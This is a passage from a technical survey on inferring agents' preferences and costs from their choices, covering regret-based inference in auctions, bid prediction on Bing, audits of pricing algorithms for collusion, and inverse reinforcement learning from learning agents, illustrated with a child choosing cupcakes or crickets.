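| Data | Equilibrium | Least relative regret | Least regret | Quantal regret |
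|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.41 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| VCG auctions | 6.46 | 7.15 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| GSP auctions | 9.73 or 9.87 | 11.06 | 8.02 | 5.09 |

These are again root mean squared errors, but for the auctions they cover all 1,500 rounds. Always guessing 30.5 coins would have given an error of 8.8, so only quantal regret clearly beat that guess in the GSP auction. Quantal regret came within six coins of the true value for 82% of bidders in both formats, compared with 57% to 63% for minimum regret. It also had the lowest error in 11 of the 12 games, and its advantage held for a wide range of $\lambda$.

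Relative regret did worst in the auctions. This casts doubt on the finding that bids on Bing averaged about 60% of the inferred value, because that finding came from relative regret. If Bing's advertisers are at all like the participants, their true values are probably lower than the inferred ones, so their bids probably average more than 60% of their true values.

Quantal regret may succeed partly because it tends to move estimates towards the middle of the list of candidates. This usually helped because the assigned values averaged 33 coins, close to the middle of the list at 30.5. In the games, the list ran from the lowest payoff in the experiment to the highest, a range that a real observer wouldn't know. Nisan and Noti report that the method still gives good results with a less accurate range, though it then works better with a larger $\lambda$.

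Minimum regret was more accurate than quantal regret in one case. In half of the games, the two players' payoffs always added up to the same total. An observer who knows this can combine both players' choices to estimate a single set of payoffs, which reduced the error of minimum regret to 1.66, compared with 1.94 for quantal regret. Quantal regret's averaging may be most useful when there is little evidence.

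*From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) sets a harder test by comparing quantal regret with four theories from behavioural economics. These theories assume that people's choices have settled into a pattern that includes human error. In one, action-sampling equilibrium, each player chooses the best reply to a remembered sample of the opponents' past moves. On the same games, action-sampling equilibrium had an error of 2.39 and quantal regret had an error of 2.32, a difference that was not statistically significant.

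The behavioural methods were more often close to the true values. Action sampling came within three points 85% of the time, compared with 81% for quantal regret, but it made more large errors. Noti used the parameter that best fitted this same experiment for three of the four theories, including action sampling, such as a sample of 12 moves. An observer who doesn't know the payoffs couldn't have found these parameters, so the comparison probably favours those three theories. Quantal regret needed only the rule of thumb for $\lambda$, and fitting $\lambda$ to the other games didn't change the results.

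### Predicting bids on Bing

Outside the laboratory, where the agent's true preferences are unknown, an observer can test an estimate by checking whether it helps predict what the agent does next. In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) did this for several thousand advertisers who bid on 13 popular search terms on Bing over two weeks.

To predict a bid, the observer has to know how the advertiser learns as well as what a click is worth to it. Noti and Syrgkanis first estimated each advertiser's value with quantal regret, because minimum regret gave values that varied more from day to day. They then assumed that every hour the advertiser checks whether a slightly higher bid would have increased its payoff, and raises or lowers its bid in proportion to the gain. In symbols,

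$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \eta \, u_t'(b_t)$$

where $b_t$ is the bid, $u_t'(b_t)$ is the slope of the payoff at that bid, and $\eta$ is a step size that they fitted to each advertiser's earlier bids. This rule, online gradient descent, has low regret when the payoff curve has a single smooth hump. They compared it with an advertiser who jumps each hour to whatever bid would have been best in the last one, and with machine learning models that looked only at past bids.

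In the first test, the methods had to predict the last tenth of each advertiser's record. In the second, they learned from an advertiser's bids at night and had to predict its bids on days when these were clearly higher. The figures are average percentage errors, without outliers:

| Method | Last tenth of the record | Days, after learning from nights |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest on the last two bids | 10.4% | 20.3% |
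| Linear model on the last two bids | 10.7% | 22.1% |
| Gradual learning | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best reply to the last hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |

Past bids were the best guide to future bids when the market changed little, and the theory of learning did not improve the predictions. When the market did change, the machine learning models kept predicting bids near the night-time level, while the gradual learner's predictions adjusted to the new clicks and costs. A search engine needs predictions that adjust in this way because it has to know what advertisers will do in circumstances that haven't yet arisen. However, the second test covered only 260 advertisers, and a busier time of day is a much milder change than a new set of auction rules.

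The results also support low regret only indirectly. On the second test, a neural network given information about clicks and costs did almost as well as the gradual learner. So did a rule that moves halfway to the best reply every hour, which had an error of 17.7% and doesn't guarantee low regret. The evidence suggests that advertisers respond gradually to their payoffs, which is consistent with several theories of learning.

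Good predictions are some evidence that the inferred value is right, because a badly wrong value would make the predicted bids drift to the wrong level. But they are weak evidence when the observer also fits the step size, because if the step is tiny, the predicted bid hardly moves, whatever a click is worth.

Noti and Syrgkanis found a sign that value per click doesn't fully describe what advertisers want. They added to their model a preference for a particular level of visibility, measured as the clicks an advertiser got as a share of those it could have got with an extremely high bid. For a typical advertiser, the error on the first test fell from 9.3% to 7.8%, and predictions improved for 68% of advertisers. If companies care about being seen, an observer who assumes they want only clicks will mistake some of this preference for a higher value per click. The participants who kept trying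 to win may have had the same preference.

### Predicting without choosing a value

Alaei and colleagues avoid choosing a single value. They explain that a small experiment can't show how advertisers will respond to new auction rules. A search engine typically tests a change on 1% of auctions or fewer, so each advertiser encounters it too rarely to notice it or learn to bid differently.

Their method keeps every set of payoffs that is consistent with the agent's choices and with a limit on regret. When the costs of the options change, the observer works out which option would now be best under each set and predicts the one that is best under the most sets. A wrong prediction reduces the number of sets that remain, because the agent's choice conflicts with many of those under which a different option would have been best.

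The child's fifty trials show how the voting works. With payoffs between 0 and 1, and regret under the square-root limit throughout the record, the cupcake's advantage was between −0.18 and 0.50. If every pair of payoffs whose difference is in that range gets an equal vote, the cupcake gets about 70% of the votes. If getting a cupcake requires a walk that reduces the child's payoff by 0.2, the cupcake gets only about 36%, so the observer predicts that the child will choose a cricket. The prediction changes once the walk reduces the payoff by more than about 0.11, even though the observer has never seen the child refuse a cupcake for being too far away.

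Alaei and colleagues judge the method by the regret of its predictions, not by how often they match the agent's choices. If two options are equally good, nobody can predict which the agent will take, but a wrong guess adds no regret. This standard suits someone who wants to choose on the agent's behalf. It is less suitable for a search engine that needs to forecast its revenue, since two bids can be worth the same to the advertiser but bring the search engine different amounts of money.

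### Inferring costs from prices

Sellers increasingly let programs set their prices. Low regret is a more natural assumption about these programs than about people, because programmers often design them to achieve it. Lomys and Magnolfi use this assumption to infer what goods cost the sellers.

They prove that sellers' average regret goes to zero if and only if the overall pattern of their prices approaches a set called the Bayes coarse correlated equilibria. In such a pattern, a seller who knows its own cost but not its rivals' costs could not expect to earn more by committing to one fixed price. An observer can therefore test each possible distribution of costs against the prices, without knowing which algorithm anyone uses or in what order it tried prices. The prices can keep moving within the set forever, in which case a method that requires them to settle into a single stable pattern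 would fail.

The programs are still learning while the observer watches, so the observer has to allow for some remaining regret. Lomys and Magnolfi take the allowance from mathematical results about how quickly low-regret algorithms learn. If the observer assumes only that a seller sees its own profits, the allowance is large and the range of possible costs is wide. If the observer assumes that sellers also know what other prices would have earned, the range is narrower, but that assumption may be false.

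They applied the method to the largest sellers on Swappa, an online marketplace for used smartphones. They estimated that a phone costs these sellers 56 to 90 dollars less than its price on centralised resale platforms, and that the sellers mark it up by an average of 21 to 51 dollars. Gazelle, a company that buys and resells used phones, has a substantially higher markup, especially on newer models. Nobody has checked these figures against the sellers' accounts. The sellers may not all use pricing programs, though the largest are the most likely to.

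### Auditing pricing programs

If sellers keep their prices high together, an observer who assumes low regret will attribute the prices to high costs. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives an example of how this can happen, with two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer values each seller's product at an amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely, and buys whichever product is the better deal, or neither. The sellers charge about 0.50 and 0.55 when they compete. Colluding raises their prices to about 0.60 and 0.66 and increases their combined earnings.

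But 0.60 is also the best price for a seller whose costs are about 0.26 when the rival charges 0.66, and 0.66 is the best price for a seller whose costs are about 0.38 when the rival charges 0.60. The minimum-regret method would therefore infer these higher costs and find no regret. It would put the first seller's profit per sale at 0.34, when it is actually 0.50.

Hartline and colleagues propose that a regulator start with a range of believable costs and check whether the seller has low regret for any of them, rather than assume low regret to find the costs. If the seller doesn't have low regret for any cost in the range, it fails the audit. In the example, a regulator who knows that the first seller's costs are 0.1 would see that it could have earned about 4% more by cutting its price to 0.52. A regulator who considers any cost up to 0.3 believable would let it pass. Nobody can both estimate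 the costs and test for collusion from the same prices without other information.

A gain of 4% is small, so the regulator needs a good estimate of how much a seller would have sold at other prices. The original proposal requires programs to try every price occasionally. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement because a seller may have good reasons never to charge certain prices. For prices the seller never tried, the auditor assumes the sales that would make the seller's regret as high as possible while still fitting the data. The seller passes only if its regret is low under that assumption.

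The audit measures swap regret, which allows a different replacement for each price the seller used. The 2025 paper proves that ordinary regret isn't strict enough. In its example, one seller uses a common type of low-regret algorithm, and the other manipulates it into charging high prices much of the time. Both earn more than they would in any correlated equilibrium, yet both end up with almost no ordinary regret, so a regulator who relied on that measure would miss the high prices. Ordinary regret can still be used here to infer the sellers' costs, because that only requires the regret to be low, which it is.

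Hartline and colleagues also audited simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a popular method for learning from rewards which action to take. These programs were given their true costs and still arrived at prices above the competitive level. Their regret was high when the auditor considered only costs close to the true ones, and low when the range extended far above them. The programs were not designed to deceive anyone, but a seller could deliberately price as if its costs were higher, just as an advertiser could give its bidding program a false value. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry, which means looking at evidence such as suppliers' prices and wages as well as the seller's choices.

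## Measuring the strength of a preference from the course of learning

Over fifty trials, the child took 40 cupcakes and 10 crickets. To infer how much more it likes cupcakes, the observer needs to know why it ate the crickets. If it sometimes grabs the wrong food by mistake, and does so less often when its preference is stronger, the proportion of crickets indicates how strong the preference is. If it was finding out what crickets taste like, the observer should look at how soon it stopped eating them. If each meal made it slightly more likely to take the cupcake next time, the observer should look at how quickly its choices shifted from crickets to cupcakes.

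Low regret is compatible with all of these explanations, so an observer who wants to measure the strength of a preference has to assume a rule that relates the worse option's payoff to how often, and for how long, the agent chooses it. With such a rule, the agent's early mistakes become evidence of how strong its preference is. Guo and colleagues point out that Stuart Russell had this in mind when he introduced inverse reinforcement learning to artificial intelligence researchers in 1998. He asked whether an observer could find the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

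### Mistakes that become rarer as they cost more

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an agent that makes Boltzmann choices with constant precision $\beta$, based on its estimates of the payoffs. They assume that these estimates approach the true payoffs, so that the agent's total error grows more slowly than the number of trials.

The observer treats the share of trials on which the agent took each option as if it were a Boltzmann probability, and works out which payoffs would produce it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this the averaging strategy. With $K$ options, and $p(a)$ for the share of option $a$, the inferred payoff is

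$$u(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln p(a) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{b} \ln p(b)\right)$$

The subtraction makes the payoffs add up to zero, which serves the same purpose as setting the cricket's payoff to 0. For two foods, the gap is the logarithm of the ratio of cupcakes to crickets, divided by the precision. With a precision of 1, the child's record gives:

| Trials used | Cupcakes | Crickets | Payoff gap |
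|---|---|---|---|
| All fifty | 40 | 10 | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| Last thirty | 29 | 1 | ln 29 = 3.37 |
| Last twenty | 20 | 0 | no finite answer |

These gaps are in units of 1/precision, so they can exceed 1. If the precision were 5, the first gap would be 0.28.

The estimate from all fifty trials is low because it includes choices the child made before it knew the foods. The first ten trials alone would give a gap of −0.41, a preference for crickets. Leaving out the early trials removes this error but also most of the crickets. One more cricket in place of a cupcake would lower the estimate from all fifty trials only from 1.39 to 1.27, but it would lower the estimate from the last thirty from 3.37 to 2.64. The last twenty trials include no crickets, but the observer can still use them to set a lower limit. A child with a gap of 1.8 would take twenty cupcakes in a row only about 5% of the time,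 so the gap is probably larger than that, but these trials don't limit how large it could be.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that after $t$ of $T$ choices, with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, every inferred payoff is within

$$\frac{2}{\kappa \beta}\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln (2KT/\varepsilon)}{t}} + \frac{f(t)}{\kappa\, t}$$

of the true one. The first term allows for luck in the agent's choices. The second allows for the agent's own ignorance, with $f(t)$ as a limit on the total error in its estimates so far. Both terms contain $\kappa$, the smallest share of any option, either in the record or in the choices of an agent that knows every payoff. A small $\kappa$ loosens the bound because the method takes logarithms. If the observed share of an option is 51% when it should be 50%, the logarithm is off by 0.02. If the share is 3% when it should be 2%, the logarithm is off by 0.41. The bound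 also applies only after the agent has tried every option at least once, which could take a long time if there are thousands of them.

The bound is too loose to be useful for the child. With $\varepsilon$ at 5% and $\kappa$ at 0.2, the first term alone is 5.8, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 340,000 trials. The bound allows for the worst case, and an ordinary statistical estimate is much tighter. If the child's chance of taking the cupcake had been the same throughout, a 95% interval for the gap would run from about 0.7 to 2.1. But the chance clearly changed, and a child with a gap of 1.39 who had finished learning would eat at most one cricket in thirty trials only about 1% of the time.

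The child may also have become more careful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that Boltzmann choice describes an inability to choose perfectly. It could describe exploration only if the precision kept rising, so that the agent eventually stopped trying worse options. If an observer holds the precision at 1 while the child learns to look before grabbing, the observer will mistake the extra care for a stronger preference.

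One of their conjectures about Boltzmann agents concerns how closely an observer can match the agent's choice probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They conjecture that the total divergence need not grow faster than $\beta\sqrt{KT}$ for a single recurring situation, and that a similar limit holds when the agent moves between situations. They prove that if the divergence is small, the option that looks best to the observer is nearly the best for the agent. Their error bound implies a weaker guarantee, because if every inferred payoff is within 0.1 of the truth, the option that looks best is at most 0.2 worse than the best one. Unlike the conjectured limit, this guarantee weakens when some option is rare.

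### Exploring for as long as necessary

Suppose that some cupcakes are stale and some crickets are well seasoned, so one taste isn't enough to tell how good either food usually is. An agent that explores efficiently will give up a terrible option after a few tries, but it needs many tries to distinguish the best option from one that is slightly worse. The longer it keeps trying an option before abandoning it, the closer that option must be in value to the best one.

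Guo and colleagues show how to turn this into a number when the observer knows which rule the agent follows. One popular rule uses upper confidence bounds (UCB). On every trial, the agent gives each option the score

$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{u}_i$ is the option's average payoff so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $T$ is the total number of trials. The square root is an allowance for how much better the option might be than it has seemed. The agent takes the option with the highest score, which shrinks that option's allowance, so it returns to the worse option whenever the difference in allowances makes up for the difference in averages.

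The observer can't see the averages but can calculate the allowances, because they depend only on how often the agent took each option. When the agent switches from the worse option to the better one for the last time, their scores are almost equal. The payoff gap is therefore roughly the difference between the allowances:

$$d \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n_{\text{worse}}}} - \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n_{\text{better}}}}$$

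Suppose that an agent makes 10,000 choices between two options and last switches near the end. The gap is about 0.27 if the agent took the worse option 184 times, and about 0.11 if it did so 737 times. The better option's allowance is small by then, and leaving it out would give rougher figures of 0.32 and 0.16.

The same count can imply a different gap under a different rule. Guo and colleagues also analyse successive elimination, where the agent takes all the options in turn and permanently drops any whose average has fallen too far behind. Under this rule, the gap is about twice the allowance when the agent drops the option. Dropping an option after 737 tries would imply a gap of 0.32, almost three times the figure for UCB. Guo and colleagues show that an observer who doesn't know the rule can't correct for this by multiplying $\sqrt{\ln T / n}$ by the same constant for every option, because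 the error would not shrink however long the record was. The order of the choices helps to tell the two rules apart, since an agent using successive elimination tries an option at regular intervals and then stops, while a UCB agent keeps returning to it.

The child doesn't fit either rule well. Under successive elimination, it would have alternated between the foods until it gave up crickets, but it took six crickets in its first ten trials and three in the next ten. UCB doesn't fit if each food always tastes the same. Just before its last cricket, the child had eaten nine crickets and at most twenty cupcakes, and a child following UCB would choose a cricket then only if the gap was at most 0.31. But with a gap that small, it would have returned to crickets by the time it had eaten 24 cupcakes, and this child ate forty without returning. Scaling all the allowances up or down doesn't help,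 because the largest possible gap scales with them. If the taste varies, a run of unusually good cupcakes could still explain the record.

Guo and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an expected error below about $1/(16\sqrt{n})$ for the payoff of an option that the agent tries $n$ times on average, whatever rule the agent follows. When the agent uses UCB or successive elimination, the error of their own method shrinks at nearly the same rate, $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$ for a fixed number of options. This is surprisingly good, because the method uses only the agent's choices, and even someone who saw every payoff and averaged them would have an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

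With two options, the error is proportional to $\sqrt{d/R}$, where $R$ is the agent's regret, so an observer learns more from an agent that explores more. Small gaps are therefore also easier to measure than large ones, since the agent takes longer to give up a nearly equal option. But the guarantee requires a long record. For the usual form of UCB, $T$ must be at least $64 \ln T / d^2$, which is about 380 trials even if the gap is 1. The gap of 0.27 in the example meets this condition at 10,000 trials, while the gap of 0.11 would need many more.

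Their simulations agree with the theory. With two options worth 1 and 0.5 on average, and between 500 and 5,000 trials, the squared error was roughly inversely proportional to the agent's regret. With four options worth 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the estimates were most accurate for the option closest to the best and least accurate for the worst.

They also tested the method on data from battery research, where engineers use rules like UCB to search for the charging procedure that makes a battery last longest. Someone who knows only the order of the tests could use the method to estimate how long the batteries lasted under each procedure, without repeating expensive experiments. The estimates for twenty procedures improved as the record of tests grew. They were better at low temperatures, where the procedures gave similar lifetimes, than at high temperatures, where lifetimes ranged from 573 to 1,208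 charging cycles. In a test based on a study of fruit-fly genes and influenza, the error was about the same with 100, 200 or 400 options.

In all of these tests, the agent was a program that followed exactly the rule the observer assumed. When the observer knows the rule but not the size of its allowances, the method gives only the relative sizes of the gaps. It can show, for example, that one option falls twice as far short of the best as another. People also choose partly at random, and Guo and colleagues leave such agents to future work.

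### Learning rate and precision

An observer who doesn't think the child explores so methodically can fit a simple learning rule to all its choices. In one common rule, the child has an estimate of each food's payoff. After eating a food, it moves that food's estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the payoff it just had. This fraction, the learning rate, determines how quickly the estimates change. The child then makes a Boltzmann choice based on its estimates, and the precision determines how consistently it chooses the food with the highest estimate.

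Suppose that both estimates start at 0, the cricket is worth 0 and the cupcake is worth $d$. After $n$ cupcakes, the probability that a child with learning rate $\alpha$ and precision $\beta$ takes another is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta d\,(1 - (1-\alpha)^n)}}$$

The precision and the gap appear only as the product $\beta d$. A child with a gap of 1 and a precision of 4 behaves exactly like a child with a gap of 4 and a precision of 1 at every stage of learning, so neither more trials nor a better statistical method can separate them. As with low regret, we can use money to fix the scale. Suppose that after the child has finished learning, it takes four cupcakes for every cricket, but only two when each cricket comes with 10p. The 10p has halved the logarithm of the ratio, so the gap between the foods is worth about 20p to the child.

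The learning rate is also hard to separate from the gap when the record is short. If the cupcakes were spread evenly within each block of ten trials, the value of $\beta d$ that best fits the child's choices is about 4 at a learning rate of 5% and about 16 at a learning rate of 1%. At the lower rate, the child likes cupcakes much more but has only begun to learn this. The record is about twice as probable at the lower rate, which is too small a difference to decide between the two estimates. The record is strong evidence against very fast learning, because a child who knew the cupcake's payoff after one taste would be over a thousand times less likely to make these choices.

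Melo (2022), in *Learning in Random Utility Models via Online Decision Problems*, studies agents that add up the past payoffs of each option, including options they didn't choose. The agents then add a random disturbance to each total and choose the option with the highest result. He interprets the scale of the disturbance both as a learning parameter and as a measure of how accurately the agent chooses. Doubling both the payoffs and the disturbance leaves the choices unchanged, so this model has the same problem of scale.

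He proves that a large class of these agents have low regret. One of them is Hedge, which makes a Boltzmann choice based on total payoffs. Its mistakes become rarer because the difference in totals grows with every trial, whereas an agent that makes a Boltzmann choice based on *average* payoffs keeps making mistakes at the same rate. Hedge fits the child's last twenty trials better. If the child follows Hedge, its learning rate multiplied by the gap is about 0.09. The usual learning rate for fifty trials with two options is 1/3, which would make the gap about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is within the range of −0.18 to 0.50 implied by low regret throughout the record. But a child that learned half as fast would need a gap of 0.54 to produce the same choices.

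### Comparing successive policies

Another way to use the course of learning is to divide the record into stages, estimate the agent's policy at each stage, and look for payoffs that explain each change in policy. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The child is always in the same state, so the policy in each block is a single number, the probability of taking the cupcake. It was about 40% in the first block, 70% in the second and 90% in the third.

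Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that the agent makes soft policy improvements. It works out how good each action would be if it followed its present policy afterwards, counting varied behaviour as a benefit in itself, and then makes a Boltzmann choice based on the result. If the observer knows the policy before the improvement, $\pi_1$, and the policy after it, $\pi_2$, a reward function that explains the change is

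$$r(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi_2(a \mid s) + \alpha \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s') \,\|\, \pi_2(\cdot \mid s')\big)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $s'$ is the next one, and $\gamma$ is the weight the agent gives to later payoffs. The KL term measures how much the agent's policy changes in the states that the action leads to. The weight $\alpha$, which is one over the precision, multiplies the whole expression, so an observer who assumes twice the true $\alpha$ will infer payoffs twice as large.

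If the agent's choices don't affect what comes next, the KL term is the same for every action, and only the logarithm of the later policy matters. The method then gives the same gap as the averaging strategy. It would give no finite answer for the child after the fourth block, when the child took only cupcakes. Comparing policies becomes useful when choices do affect what comes next. Even then the answer isn't unique, because adding a bonus for entering a state and an equivalent penalty for leaving it would not change which policy is best.

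Jacq and colleagues first tried the formula on a small grid where an agent earns or loses points as it moves. The agent scored −19.7 by moving at random, then made one soft improvement that raised its score to 0.72. From that single improvement, an observer who knew both policies exactly and how the grid worked recovered a reward function that led to the best possible score, 5.68.

With samples of behaviour in place of exact policies, the results were less impressive but still good. The observer saw 1,000 actions after each improvement and had to study agents that learned in four different ways:

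| How the agent learned | Agent's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer used 0.7 for $\alpha$, although the true value in the experiment was 0.3, and still usually did better than the agent. This is encouraging for someone who wants to use the inferred payoffs to choose actions, but it isn't evidence that the observer measured the payoffs' size correctly, because a reward function on the wrong scale can still lead to good actions.

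They also tested the method on four simulated robots, scoring performance so that the agent's first observed policy got 0 and its last got 1. Observers trained on the inferred rewards scored 1.54, 1.40 and 1.53 on three of the robots. Some of this success may come from imitation, because the observer's reward function and policy both started as copies of the agent's latest behaviour, and the observer then trained for longer.

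On the fourth robot, a one-legged hopper, the observer scored −0.99, far worse than the agent's first observed policy. The hopper often fell over early in training, and Jacq and colleagues suspect that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding. They did not test this explanation, but the risk is plausible for any method that learns from beginners, because a beginner that often fails in the same way can appear to prefer that outcome.

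Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) object in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* that real learners don't improve at every step. They assume only that the agent changes its policy in the direction that would raise its expected payoff fastest, even if the step is too large and lowers the payoff. The observer uses each candidate reward function to predict the agent's policy changes, then picks the function whose predictions are closest to the actual changes.

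This method uses how fast the child learns. Let the child's policy be the logarithm of its odds of taking the cupcake, which rose from −0.41 in the first block to 0.85 in the second and 2.20 in the third. If the child takes the cupcake with probability $p$, the assumption implies that each change is $\alpha d\, p(1-p)$, where $\alpha$ is now the learning rate per block. The two changes are 1.25 and 1.35, and they fit best when $\alpha d$ is about 5.7. As before, the method estimates the gap only as part of a product, this time with the learning rate. Ramponi and colleagues can estimate an unknown learning rate alongside the rewards, but they rescale the true and inferred rewards before comparing them, so their tests measure whether the relative sizes are right.

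They point out that a beginner can reveal things that an expert never would. A racing driver learning a new circuit gets into dangerous situations and then learns to avoid them, while an expert avoids them from the start. But each learner improves only a limited number of times before it has nothing left to learn. More steps also can't remove all of the error, because some of it comes from estimating each direction of improvement from too little behaviour, though this made no visible difference in their experiments.

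In a grid with five kinds of region, Ramponi and colleagues' method recovered the rewards of agents that learned in four different ways. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed for one of the four and needed more steps for two others. The newer method also succeeded on the hopper, but the comparison was uneven because Ramponi and colleagues described the hopper's reward with two relevant quantities, distance moved and effort used, while the older method had to learn a reward function with a neural network.

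*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also studies an agent that follows the gradient, but assumes that the learning rate is small and that the observer knows it. Knowing the rate would determine the scale. If the child's learning rate were 10 per block, for example, its gap would be 0.57. It is reasonable to assume that the observer knows the rate of a program whose settings are public, but a child's learning rate can't be looked up.

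### Learning what the agent believed

A doctor who changes how they choose patients for liver transplants may have learned something about which patients benefit, while still wanting the same thing. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) try to infer both the payoffs and the agent's changing beliefs about them. The observer sees the features of each patient and organ, and which patient received the organ, but not how satisfied the doctor was with the result.

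They assume that an option's expected payoff is a weighted sum of its features. The doctor doesn't know the weights, but begins with some belief about them and updates it by Bayes' rule after every decision. To choose, the doctor draws one set of weights at random from this belief and makes a Boltzmann choice as if those weights were correct. The observer guesses the true weights and the doctor's initial belief, then samples histories of payoffs and beliefs that could explain the decisions. The observer uses these histories to improve the guess and repeats the process.

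By inferring how payoffs change over time, we can answer questions that a single set of payoffs can't. In one of the paper's examples, clinicians have been basing a decision on feature C, and a guideline recommends using A and B instead. If the inferred importance of A rises but that of B doesn't, the guideline has only half succeeded, and its writers can revise it.

The initial belief matters for the child too. A child who had heard that crickets were delicious might eat six in its first ten trials even if it liked cupcakes far more. An observer who assumed that it started neutral would underestimate either its learning rate or its preference. An observer who includes beliefs in the model has more to estimate from the same choices, and Hüyük and colleagues treat the amount of noise in the payoffs as known. They also offer a method that drops Bayes' rule and assumes only that behaviour changes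 smoothly.

Without further assumptions, neither method can distinguish a change in the agent's beliefs from a change in its aims. For example, if doctors began to care more about how long a patient had waited, the model would represent this as a discovery about the benefits of giving organs to the patients who had waited longest.

### Testing the models on later choices

The child's fifty trials therefore give very different strengths of preference, depending on how the observer thinks the child learns. One way to compare the models is to fit each to the first thirty trials, when the child took 20 cupcakes and 10 crickets, and then calculate the probability it gives to the child taking only cupcakes in the last twenty. The strengths below come from all the usable trials, with the precision or learning rate that multiplies the gap set to 1. The figures for models in which the child learns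 are approximate.

| Model of the child | Inferred gap | Chance of twenty cupcakes in trials 31–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice with no learning | 1.39 | 0.0003 |
| Estimates that move 5% per taste | 4 | 0.2 |
| Estimates that move 1% per taste | 16 | 0.45 |
| Hedge | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Gradient learning by blocks | 5.7 | 0.33 |

The later choices are strong evidence against the model with no learning, under which the child would keep eating crickets a third of the time. They hardly distinguish between the other models, although the inferred gaps range from 0.09 to 16. Part of this range comes from differences in units, since a precision of 1 doesn't mean the same thing in every model. But the two models whose estimates move by a fixed percentage use the same units, and their gaps still differ by a factor of four.

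Even with much richer data, models often differ only slightly in how well they fit later choices. *IBCB* (2024) infers the payoffs of an agent that updates its behaviour after each batch of decisions, whether or not the agent chooses at random. On records set aside for testing, the method scored about 0.84 on a measure of fit, compared with 0.82 for a version of inverse reinforcement learning and 0.78 for a simpler baseline. The margins of error for the two best methods overlap.

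To test the size of a preference, the observer should hold out some choices whose predicted frequency depends on it. Once the child has learned to take cupcakes over crickets, every model predicts more cupcakes, whatever gap it infers between the two foods, so a third food gives a more informative test. Suppose that a child makes Boltzmann choices, has finished learning, and takes four cupcakes for every cricket and two crickets for every apple. The inferred gaps are ln 4 and ln 2, so the gap between cupcakes and apples should be ln 8. The child should then take the cupcake about 89% of the time when choosing between those two. If it does so only 70% of the time, the model has the strengths wrong, even though it correctly predicts which food the child prefers in every pair.

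## When a change in choices does not show a preference

The learning models in the last section give different estimates of how much the child likes cupcakes, but they all assume that it took more of them because it learned how much it liked each food. The same fifty choices could also have come from a child who had no preference, whose tastes changed, who gave up on crickets too soon, or whose cupcakes improved halfway through.

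### Habit

Perhaps taking a food makes the child more likely to take it again, whatever it tasted like. Mathematicians describe this kind of process with an urn named after George Pólya. The urn starts with one ball for cupcakes and one for crickets. On every trial the child draws a ball at random, takes that food, and puts the ball back with another of the same kind. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007), Pólya introduced the urn to model the spread of disease, among other things.

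A child who follows this rule has no preference, but its record can easily look as if it has one. If its first draw is a cupcake, it takes another with probability 2/3, and then a third with probability 3/4. After fifty draws, the probability of exactly $k$ cupcakes is

$$\binom{50}{k} \, \frac{k!\,(50-k)!}{51!} = \frac{1}{51}$$

so every total from 0 to 50 is equally likely. A split of 40 to 10 or more extreme, in either direction, covers 22 of the 51 totals, which makes its probability about 43%. If the child had chosen by tossing a coin, the probability would have been about 1 in 42,000.

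Watching the child for longer doesn't show whether they prefer cupcakes. The proportion of cupcakes settles as the trials continue, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A child who still takes cupcakes 80% of the time after a thousand trials may just have drawn a few cupcake balls by chance at the start. Economists call this "lock-in", and Pemantle writes that researchers in many fields have rediscovered it and that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation of it.

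Watching more children helps. One child with an urn takes at least 40 cupcakes with probability 11/51, or about 22%. The probability that five independent children all do so is about 0.0005. This figure applies only if the observer names cupcakes in advance, since the probability that all five take at least 40 of the same food, whichever it is, is twice as high. The children must also be independent, because if they copy each other, or if the cupcake is always on the right, five similar records are not much better evidence than one.

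The order of the choices is evidence too. Draws from a Pólya urn are exchangeable, so the probability of a record depends on how many of each food it contains, not on their order. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) describes this urn as the simplest process in which an event becomes more likely each time it happens. The urn could easily produce forty cupcakes, but the ten crickets would be just as likely to come at the end as at the beginning. Fisher's exact test, which gave a *p*-value of about 0.001 for the child's first and last twenty trials, only requires every order to be equally likely, so it is valid against this kind of habit even though the draws aren't independent.

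The record fits better with a stronger habit, in which the child chooses each food with probability proportional to the *square* of its number of balls. An early lead grows, and the child eventually takes the same food forever. After the child's first twenty trials, the urn would hold 12 cupcake balls and 10 cricket balls. From there, the ordinary urn would produce at least 29 cupcakes in the next thirty trials about 0.02% of the time. The squared version would do so about 1.8% of the time, which is still rare but roughly eighty times as likely. The order of one child's choices is therefore good evidence against a weak habit but much poorer evidence against a strong one.

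### How much of human learning is habit

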